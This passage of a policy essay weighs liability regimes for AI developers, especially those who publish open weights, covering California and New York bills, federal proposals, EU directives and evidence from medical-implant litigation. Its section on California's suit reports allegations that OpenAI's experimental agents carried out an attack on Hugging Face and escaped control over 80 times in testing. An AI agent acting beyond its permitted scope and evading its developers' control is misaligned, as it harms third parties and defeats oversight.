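More broadly, Ball argues that courts are the wrong place to govern frontier AI development. Judges and juries with no special expertise would set the first standards, in the order that accidents happened, and one bad ruling could set back the whole American industry. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners aren't liable when a customer uses it for fraud. Ball instead proposes a voluntary system in which government-licensed private bodies certify developers that meet their safety standards. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

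The telephone comparison is weaker for AI than it looks because many of the industries with this protection are, as Ball acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated. AI developers would gain the protection first and face only the regulation they chose. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, also sees no evidence that courts will handle AI worse than they handled the internet, for which they adjusted tort law without replacing it.

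Certification might suit open developers better than a jury trial, since they would know the standard before publishing. But Ball's list of safeguards includes monitoring users for illicit requests, which open developers often can't do. Open developers would need separate standards, which Ball's proposal allows for.

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, rejects the idea that openness itself deserves protection. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) traces that idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) compares donated software to donated food. Under the common law, generosity did not reduce a donor's liability for tainted food, although legislatures later gave donors limited safe harbors. The comparison may even understate the case for a duty of care, because people who eat donated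 food at least get a meal, while patients in a hospital attacked with a released model may have gained nothing from it.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) also proposes holding open and proprietary models to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbor for genuine noncommercial research. The safe harbor would protect some universities but not a startup or a company like Meta. Equal standards would still burden developers who publish weights more if they included duties to monitor users or repair the model after release. Choi's argument supports a duty to take reasonable care, which a publisher can meet by testing before release, but it does not support holding publishers liable regardless of care.

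Supporters of strict liability reply that deterring some releases is the purpose of the law. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI. The same principle appears in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam engine that had set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for its damage, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". On this view, a developer that can't find an insurer for its model should not publish it.

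That conclusion is convincing if the insurer refuses because the model is too dangerous. But an insurer may also refuse because it has no record of past losses to set a premium from, in which case the refusal is weak evidence of danger. The judge's test also counts only what the owner of the machine earns. An open model may earn its developer nothing and still bring hospitals, researchers and software makers benefits that far exceed the harm it does.

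## What have liability laws and bills asked of model developers?

The main American bills that would have held AI developers responsible for what others do with their models have failed or stalled. California and New York instead enacted laws that mostly require large developers to disclose how they manage risks. The European Union has gone further by extending strict liability for defective products to software marketed from December 9, 2026. Ordinary tort law applies alongside these laws.

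A liability law could deter open releases to a degree that depends mainly on which developers it covers, whether the original developer is liable for altered copies, what conduct protects a developer from liability, and how much a developer may have to pay. Opponents described the bills as harsher on several of these points than the final texts were.

### SB 1047 and the predictions about it

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. An early draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, would have required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Few developers could have given that assurance about a general-purpose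 model that did not exist yet. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the early bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that people could reasonably expect to perform about as well. It would therefore have covered cheaper models as training methods improved.

In mid-June 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI* argued that the bill would have a very different effect from the one Wiener seemed to intend. *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products* (Miller, 2024) reported that developers and investors objected to holding people liable when they make no profit from a model and can't control what others do with it. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* predicted that the bill could discourage developers from sharing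 models and concentrate AI development in a few institutions.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between June 5 and August 22. One California Legislature draft replaced the determination before training with an optional exemption for models that developers judged safe. The final text included neither the determination nor the exemption.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. These thresholds excluded hobbyists, universities and nearly all startups. A company that adapted someone else's covered model counted as the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

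Below that level, the original developer kept some responsibility for altered copies. It had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any derivatives from causing "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. It also could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

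The bill's definition of a derivative was confusing. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap retraining that removes safeguards. But the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, so they could not safely have ignored cheap changes.

Under the final text, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives it controlled, and had to report safety incidents only for those. It did not have to switch off copies on strangers' computers, which critics often said was impossible. The developer also had to make its model's actions traceable, but only "to the extent reasonably possible".

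The final text does not support the strongest prediction, that the bill would end open releases, because a developer could have tested a large model, found no serious danger and published the weights. But the critics were right that the bill held developers responsible for copies they no longer controlled. If testing showed that a model could cause a critical harm once someone removed its safeguards, the developer might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Wiener and his supporters would have seen that as the law's purpose.

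The bill offered developers no safe harbor. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison could have hurt developers of open models, because most companies with similarly powerful models kept them closed and could cite monitoring as a precaution.

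The bill made some allowance for marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models, such as a textbook or website. The exclusion did not apply if the only other source was a rival's equally capable model.

Only the state attorney general could sue under the bill. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and punitive damages, which had no such limit, so a developer could have lost more than these amounts after a disaster.

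Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) say the concern was which models the bill covered. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on models' size without adequately considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Because of the veto, nobody could test the predictions about the bill. They are evidence of what developers feared, though those fears may have been about an earlier draft.

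### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law dropped safety and liability provisions and that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken it.

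New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December under an agreement to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

| Text | Developers covered | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Those that trained a model with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned one on a large scale | Yes | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages |
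| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that trained a model with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies above $500 million in annual revenue | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended, in effect from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

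SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold and its requirements for published safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns. It dropped the annual outside audit, the shutdown capability and the duty to take reasonable care over derivative models. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to make a required disclosure or for breaking its own published plan, but not for harm that someone else causes with an altered copy of its model.

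An open developer can do nearly everything SB 53 requires before it publishes the weights or from its own records afterwards. The costs are small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The law may have a larger indirect effect, because a victim who sues for negligence can use the company's safety plan as evidence. If the company skipped a test it had promised in the plan, it would have trouble arguing that it had been careful.

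Ben Brooks's AI Frontiers essay lists five states that had tried by August 2025 to codify or expand developers' liability when third parties misuse or modify their models: California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont. California's SB 1047 fits that description, but its SB 53 does not. Amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the provision that came closest to fitting it. Counting bills would therefore overstate the liability developers actually face under state AI laws.

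### California's 2026 session

According to Pillsbury, the original version of California's SB 813 would have given AI developers a defense against certain lawsuits if they had private organizations certify their systems. By May 2025, the proposed protection was weaker. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, so a victim could still win by proving otherwise.

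SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's account of the two laws covers standards for verifiers and auditors but doesn't mention immunity. A developer can still offer a favorable assessment as evidence of care, but that protects it much less than a presumption the victim has to overcome.

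OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's auditing standards would conflict with national and international ones. Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to adopt such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

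California also expanded liability for companion chatbots. WilmerHale reports that SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, lets a child harmed by a violation of its chatbot rules sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf. The law applies to services that interact with minors, so a developer that only publishes weights is probably not covered, though a company that builds a chatbot from those weights may be.

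Open-source developers obtained changes to a California age-checking law, which had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the 2025 law required operating-system providers to ask users' ages and pass an age range to applications. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux often have no user accounts through which to ask. A 2026 bill, AB 1856, excluded those who distribute software under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it, and clarified that the duties did not apply to people who only contribute components. Slater concludes that a law's duties should reflect what each party knows and controls, but does not argue that open developers should be exempt from regulation.

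SB 1000, a bill to amend California's AI Transparency Act, raised the same problem more directly for AI models. The act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put a machine-readable label in their output. If a company licenses its generator to someone who disables the labels, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. One draft of SB 1000 would have shortened that deadline to 48 hours, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill would also have removed the act's threshold of a million monthly users, so the duties would apply to small developers too.

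Hugging Face, Mozilla, the code-sharing company GitHub and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable. They proposed that developers only have to tell users about good practice in a model's documentation. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, accused the companies of deliberately misunderstanding the licenses. It argued that none of them released a complete generative AI system under an open-source license, and that the best-known free software license already covers cases where legal duties conflict with its terms.

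A June 2026 amendment limited the revocation duty to licensees the developer could identify and stated that developers did not have to monitor how licensees used a model. This removed most of the burden for developers who let strangers download weights, since they usually can't identify their licensees. The bill was still awaiting an Assembly vote in late August, so its final terms may differ. Even without the bill, the act will prohibit websites from knowingly offering the weights of a covered generator for download if it does not add the labels, starting January 1, 2027. A cautious site might remove models whose compliance it can't check, including some that comply.

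### Two federal bills

U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would expose developers of open models to much more liability than SB 1047 would have. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, with support from groups representing plaintiffs' lawyers, according to a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee. It covers any software that uses machine learning to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It has no compute threshold, minimum company size or exemption for open-source or noncommercial developers, so a student who posts a small model online counts as a developer under the bill.

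A victim could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the model or warning about its risks, or that the model did not perform as explicitly promised. The developer would also be strictly liable if the model was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The bill's defense for altered models would help open developers very little. It applies only to strict liability and only to harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", which is a change the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated. If the model in the earlier hospital attack came from a company whose license permitted any modification, the company would probably lose the defense on both grounds, because it authorized changes in general and could easily have foreseen the removal of safeguards. A company that hosts its model and forbids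 such changes would have a better chance of using the defense.

The company could still argue that the model was not defective. For claims of careless design, the victim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Ball worried that victims would always name hosted access as the safer alternative. But the bill defines design as the product's characteristics, training data, training and testing, and does not mention how a developer releases it. A court might therefore refuse to treat hosted access as an alternative design, though the definition is open to argument. The requirement to identify an alternative also does not clearly apply to the strict liability claim.

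Other parts of the bill would matter more to publishers of weights than to companies that host their models:

- The bill bars terms that unreasonably limit liability. Standard open-source licenses disclaim nearly all of it, so courts might not enforce those disclaimers.
- It applies to suits filed after enactment even when the conduct came earlier, which Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, consider a possible problem of due process and fairness. A hosted provider could change or withdraw an old model when the bill passed. A publisher could not.
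- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the business using the model can be liable in its place. An American company that ran a Chinese open model might have to pay for a flaw in its design, which would give it a reason to choose a model from a developer with money and an American address.

The proposed AI LEAD Act would set no cap on damages and would cover harms including financial loss and emotional distress. Obeying other safety rules would count in the developer's favor but would not rule out liability. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill only as introduced.

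U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead modestly reduce developers' liability, by protecting them from lawsuits over errors that their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. In return, the developer would have to publish a technical description of the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, tell professionals about its known limitations, and update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious failure. The act would not protect developers who behave recklessly.

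An open developer could meet these conditions, because they concern documents rather than control over users. But the immunity doesn't cover the harms that make a model dual-use. It wouldn't apply to a criminal's attack on a hospital, for example, because the criminal is not a professional serving a client and working attack code is not an error as the bill defines one. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Lummis's office, fairly denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity". The bill could encourage someone to publish a medical model, but it would hardly affect the decision to publish one that finds software flaws.

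PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee, although the bill's text set an effective date of December 1, 2025. Both federal bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault, but it would not have made developers strictly liable. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Developers can still be liable under national negligence rules, but victims must prove their case without the help the directive would have given them.

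The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and the EU's member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, and in technically complex cases a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. This gives claimants some of the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal would have offered.

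The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not apply to products that companies put on the European market before December 9, 2026. A developer that published weights in November 2026 would not become liable under the directive for those weights, but a new version published in January 2027 could be covered. The AI LEAD Act treats earlier conduct differently.

The exemption for free and open-source software covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for anyone to use, change and share, and asks for nothing in return, is probably exempt. If a company then builds the model into a medical app, the company is liable for defects in the app, including those that came from the model, and the university is still exempt.

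If a company gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service, a court could find that the release was part of the company's commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. A model whose license forbids some uses or excludes some users may not count as free and open-source software. Many of the best-known open models come from companies, so the exemption for free and open-source software is least certain for the developers most able to publish powerful weights.

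The directive puts less liability on original developers for altered copies than the AI LEAD Act would. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the altered product. *The Open Weight Paradox* accordingly assigns product liability for models with their safeguards removed to those who deploy them. It also acknowledges that liability does little about noncommercial misuse. A criminal who alters a model for private use puts nothing on the market and is unlikely to pay damages. The victim would have to argue that the original model was already defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove, and courts have not yet decided whether that counts as a defect.

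In one respect, keeping control of a model adds to a company's liability in Europe. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product was still within its control. A company that hosts its model clearly has that control. A company that publishes its model may be able to issue a corrected version, but it can't install that version on other people's machines, so it has a better argument that it isn't responsible for later problems.

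The directive puts no ceiling on compensation, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of data they don't use for work. If an attacker used a defective model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income. Much of the damage from large cyberattacks falls on businesses, so the directive probably does less to deter the release of models with strong cyber skills than the words "strict liability" imply.

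### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, relying mainly on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than a new AI statute. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that many people share. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

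The models were experimental, and OpenAI had not released them. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out of some models during training and experiments. If the state wins on this theory, a developer can't escape liability by keeping a dangerous model's weights private. The suit also weakens the claim that the law singles out open developers, although it concerns what OpenAI's own agents did rather than a stranger's misuse of a published model.

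Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The profits and court orders the state seeks could matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

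OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published reports on the attack and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the state's claims, so the suit shows only that an attorney general considers existing law strong enough to bring a case.

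The state could try a similar nuisance claim against a company that published weights, but the remedy would be harder to design. A judge can order OpenAI to isolate its test systems or monitor its agents, but a court order couldn't recall published weights. The court could only make the publisher pay or restrict its later releases.

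## How much has liability reduced innovation in other industries?

Liability has sharply reduced innovation in at least one industry. After patients sued the companies that supplied materials for medical implants, patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. But lawsuits against the device makers themselves delayed new products without slowing research, and studies of large manufacturers and of doctors found that more liability often coincided with more innovation. Laws on AI developers' liability were never enacted or are too new for anyone to measure their effects in this way, so the best numbers come from these older industries.

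### Why chemical companies stopped supplying implant makers

Companies that make heart valves, artificial joints and other implants buy plastics and silicone from large chemical companies, which sell the same materials to carmakers and textile mills. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened when those suppliers began to fear lawsuits.

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons liked the product at first, but after several years they noticed implants breaking apart and patients losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay.

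DuPont had a strong defense. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of its material, and it had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. It routinely told implant makers that it did not make its materials for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgment. The common-law protection for makers of sound components also covered raw materials. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but patients had filed 651 lawsuits, and the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

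Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants and began to leave the implant market. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling to makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told its customers it would do the same within about a year, because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with them. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of product liability suits as the main reason. Many of the others would sell only to customers that agreed to cover the supplier's legal losses and could prove they had the money.

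A simple model from the study shows why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the material costs nothing to produce. Without liability, a supplier with no competitors earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of *l* dollars, the best price rises to (1 + *l*)/2 and the share of makers who buy falls to (1 − *l*)/2. With *l* at 40 cents, the price is 70 cents and 30% of the makers buy. Once *l* reaches $1, no price both covers the legal cost and attracts a customer. When the material in an implant is worth five cents, even a small chance of a lawsuit is enough to reach that point.

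### How much implant patenting fell

Galasso and Luo studied 46,645 medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They divided the patent office's narrow technology categories into implants and other devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed. Before 1990, an implant category averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than a category of other devices. After 1990, the other categories averaged 2.06 patents a year, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They averaged about 0.98, or 36% less.

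This calculation assumes that nothing else set implants apart after 1990. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, but patients might have grown afraid of all implants, or implant makers might have worried about being sued themselves. To check, the economists looked at foreign implant makers, which faced the same product liability law when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy polymers from suppliers elsewhere. American companies' implant patenting fell considerably more than foreign companies' did. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant procedures compared with other procedures.

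Galasso and Luo also checked whether companies had moved their researchers from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. When they dropped companies that patented in both, the estimated decline shrank by at most 17%. Using drug patents as the comparison group instead gave similar results.

Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new high-risk implants fell by about half. These applications come closer to a product's release than patents do. The estimate leaves out two unusual product types. It is also less certain than the one for patents, because companies apply to the FDA long after they invent a device.

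Patenting of the polymers did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. The implant market was worth only about 0.005% of what suppliers earned from other industries, so losing it gave them no reason to do less research. A study of only the companies being sued would have missed the effect on implants. In the published version of the study, Galasso and Luo (2022) again report a large effect on implants and no significant effect on polymers.

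The 2019 draft estimates that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. This is not a net loss, because it mostly leaves out what society gained from fewer failed implants. But the suppliers' exit seems to have prevented good inventions as well as poor ones, since patenting fell among both the most and the least cited inventions.

### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

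In August 1998 Congress passed an act exempting suppliers of raw materials and bulk components for implants from liability, as long as they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and their material is not itself dangerous or defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss it from a case early. By 2016 suppliers had relied on the act in five cases and won all five.

Four or five years after the act, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It did not rise above that level afterwards. Postponed inventions would have pushed it higher, so the inventions missing from the 1990s were probably lost for good. Galasso and Luo don't claim that the act caused the recovery. Implant makers had also been looking for other suppliers and materials, and had offered suppliers better contracts and insurance.

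If the act helped, it probably did so by making lawsuits shorter and cheaper. Suppliers already had good defenses before 1998, and DuPont's worked each time a case reached trial. This suggests that a safe harbor could matter to AI developers even in cases they would eventually have won, provided they can invoke it before spending years in court.

### Lawsuits against the device makers themselves

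Manufacturers have more to lose by abandoning a product than suppliers of cheap materials do. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. For each company and product category, it compared how often the company applied to the FDA to sell a new device in years with and without mass litigation over its devices in that category.

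Companies that were sued over a type of device applied for at least one new device of that type in 37% of the years without litigation. During litigation, that share fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The litigation lasted seven years on average, and applications recovered around the second year after it ended. Other companies selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new ones, but their decline was half as large. The defendants' applications in other product categories did not decline.

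The companies did not file fewer patents during litigation, and may have filed more. They kept inventing but held back new products, partly because a redesign can help a plaintiff argue that the old design was defective. An AI developer being sued over a model might hesitate to publish a safer version for the same reason.

The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and during litigation a larger share of the companies' patents concerned safety. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the rate of harm.

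A bad product could cause both the lawsuits and the delay in replacing it. To separate the two, the economists used two features of American regulation that changed the chance of a lawsuit:

- From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let some manufacturers report problems to a database that it kept from the public, and 5.8 million reports went there. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not.
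- In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over designs that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then fell relative to other high-risk devices.

Both methods confirmed that litigation reduced new products and gave larger estimates than the simple comparison. But when the economists allowed for changes over time within each company's narrowest technology areas, the estimate fell by about half. Only 28 of the 2,089 product categories ever had mass litigation, so the results depend on a small number of disputes.

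The finding about hidden reports may also matter for AI laws that require developers to report incidents. Public reports could lead to more lawsuits as well as more knowledge about the risks.

Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability generally does not substantially discourage investment in innovation. Their evidence on research supports this conclusion better than their evidence on products does. A seven-year delay would be serious for an AI model, because other models may surpass it within months.

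### Where more liability went along with more innovation

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers' liability costs, as a share of sales, with their research spending and new products. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) reports that companies with moderate liability costs did more research and introduced more products than those with low costs, but that the relationship reversed at very high costs. Viscusi and Moore estimated that, at its average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%.

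A likely explanation is that moderate liability rewards companies for finding safer designs, while very high liability makes it cheaper to leave the market. But Viscusi and Moore compared different companies over a few years, not the same companies before and after a change in the law. They also found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs, so innovation may have attracted lawsuits rather than liability affecting innovation. Viscusi acknowledges that it is hard to tell which caused which.

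Economists draw different conclusions from this study. Galasso and Luo cite it as evidence that liability encourages innovation on average. Viscusi emphasizes the harm to innovation when liability is high, and argues that courts make unpredictable awards and treat new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones. He also cites work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who associated state limits on liability with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. That result is hard to reconcile with the safer devices in the litigation study. However, it covers almost all non-motor-vehicle accidents, and the states with limits may have differed from the others in other ways.

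If the same curve applies to AI, a company that publishes weights could be on the part where liability reduces innovation, because it may earn almost nothing directly from the model and even a modest legal cost would be large relative to sales. However, Viscusi and Moore measured the ratio of liability costs to sales for whole companies, and a large company could pay for the lawsuits with revenue from its other business.

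The strongest evidence that liability can encourage innovation concerns doctors. Many states cap the damages that juries can award for pain and suffering, and 25 states introduced or removed such caps between 1985 and 2005. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared medical device patenting by inventors in those states with patenting elsewhere. Patenting was about 14% lower while a cap was in force, or about four fewer patents a year for a state with 28, the median for states without a cap.

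Their explanation is that doctors who fear malpractice suits buy devices that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, such as better monitors or tools for difficult deliveries. A cap on damages weakens that demand. It also makes doctors more willing to try risky new devices, but this effect was smaller on average. Consistent with this explanation, patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and hardly at all in dentistry. The caps had no significant effect on patents for nonmedical measuring instruments, which makes it less likely that those states were becoming less inventive overall. They also had no significant effect on the most cited medical patents, so the lost inventions were probably not the most important.

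Making users liable could increase demand for some AI models in the same way. If a hospital had to pay patients whose records were stolen, it would have more reason to use a model that finds flaws in its software. But the bills in the previous section mostly make developers liable, and the study of damage caps did not measure how companies respond to their own liability.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

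Congress has also limited liability for products that companies were abandoning or could not easily insure. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited vaccine makers' liability and set up a program that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. Amy Finkelstein found in 2004 that three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. Such policies raise demand for vaccines, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of liability relief.

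Viscusi writes in *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics* that liability insurance came to cost light-aircraft manufacturers an average of $100,000 per plane, and that this led Cessna to stop production. Victims or their families sued the manufacturer after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small planes once they were 18 years old. Cessna later resumed making small piston-engine planes, which is consistent with the act having helped. But one company's return doesn't show how many new designs the act led to, and demand for planes also changes with the economy.

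Another example from Viscusi shows how a company can leave a market without losing in court. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive. Annual sales were only $11 million, and Searle discontinued the product.

### Is an open developer like a polymer supplier?

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw, as they did from implants. They expect withdrawal when a large company supplies a general-purpose input to many industries, many of its customers would go bankrupt after a serious accident, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to write a contract that covers it. A large company that publishes weights fits this description well. If a startup builds a faulty product on an open model and goes bankrupt, its victims have the same reason to sue the model's developer that Vitek's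 patients had to sue DuPont. The developer also can't ask its users to cover its legal losses, as DuPont could, because it doesn't know who they are.

But DuPont could avoid most of the legal risk by giving up a tiny market, and keep selling to everyone else. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't exclude the riskiest industry, so to avoid the risk it has to withhold the model from everybody and give up the whole gain from publishing. The same legal cost is therefore less likely to stop an open release than to stop sales of a polymer to implant makers, but when it does stop a release, more people lose something. A company that hosts its model is closer to DuPont's position, because it can refuse medical or cybersecurity customers and keep the rest.

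Companies that build on open models would also have more alternatives than American implant makers did. When DuPont stopped deliveries, its American customers had to use up their stocks and search for new materials. Foreign implant makers, which had other suppliers, suffered less. Model weights don't run out, so users could keep running an old model after its developer stopped publishing new ones, or switch to a Chinese model. Liability that applied only to American developers might therefore reduce innovation by users less than suppliers' liability reduced implant patenting, at least until the old models became outdated.

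The comparison is weakest for the most dangerous models. DuPont supplied an ordinary material that Vitek made into an implant that failed, whereas the developer of a model that can write working attack code supplies the dangerous ability itself. The 1998 act does not protect a supplier whose material is dangerous, so a similar law for AI might protect the developer of an ordinary language model but not of one with strong cyber skills.

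Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the case for product liability is weak for many products, partly because companies that hurt their customers lose sales. They distinguish product liability from liability for harm to strangers. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model are usually strangers to its developer, and customers may keep using the model even if criminals use it too. If lawmakers removed liability for misuse of AI models, market pressure would therefore replace less of the lost deterrence than it would for ordinary products.

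The estimates range from a 36% decline in implant patents and a 40% decline in the chance of a new device during litigation to a 15% increase in research spending at average liability costs. None of these percentages can be applied to AI releases. A company can keep filing patents while it holds back products, as the device makers did, so a count of AI patents or research papers could miss a deterrent effect on releases. The studies also measured changes in liability that are hard to compare with any AI law. Galasso and Luo know that implant suppliers' legal risk rose suddenly in 1990, but not by how many dollars per sale, so nobody can calculate how a larger or smaller increase would have affected even implants.

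## What would a requirement of government permission cost an open release?

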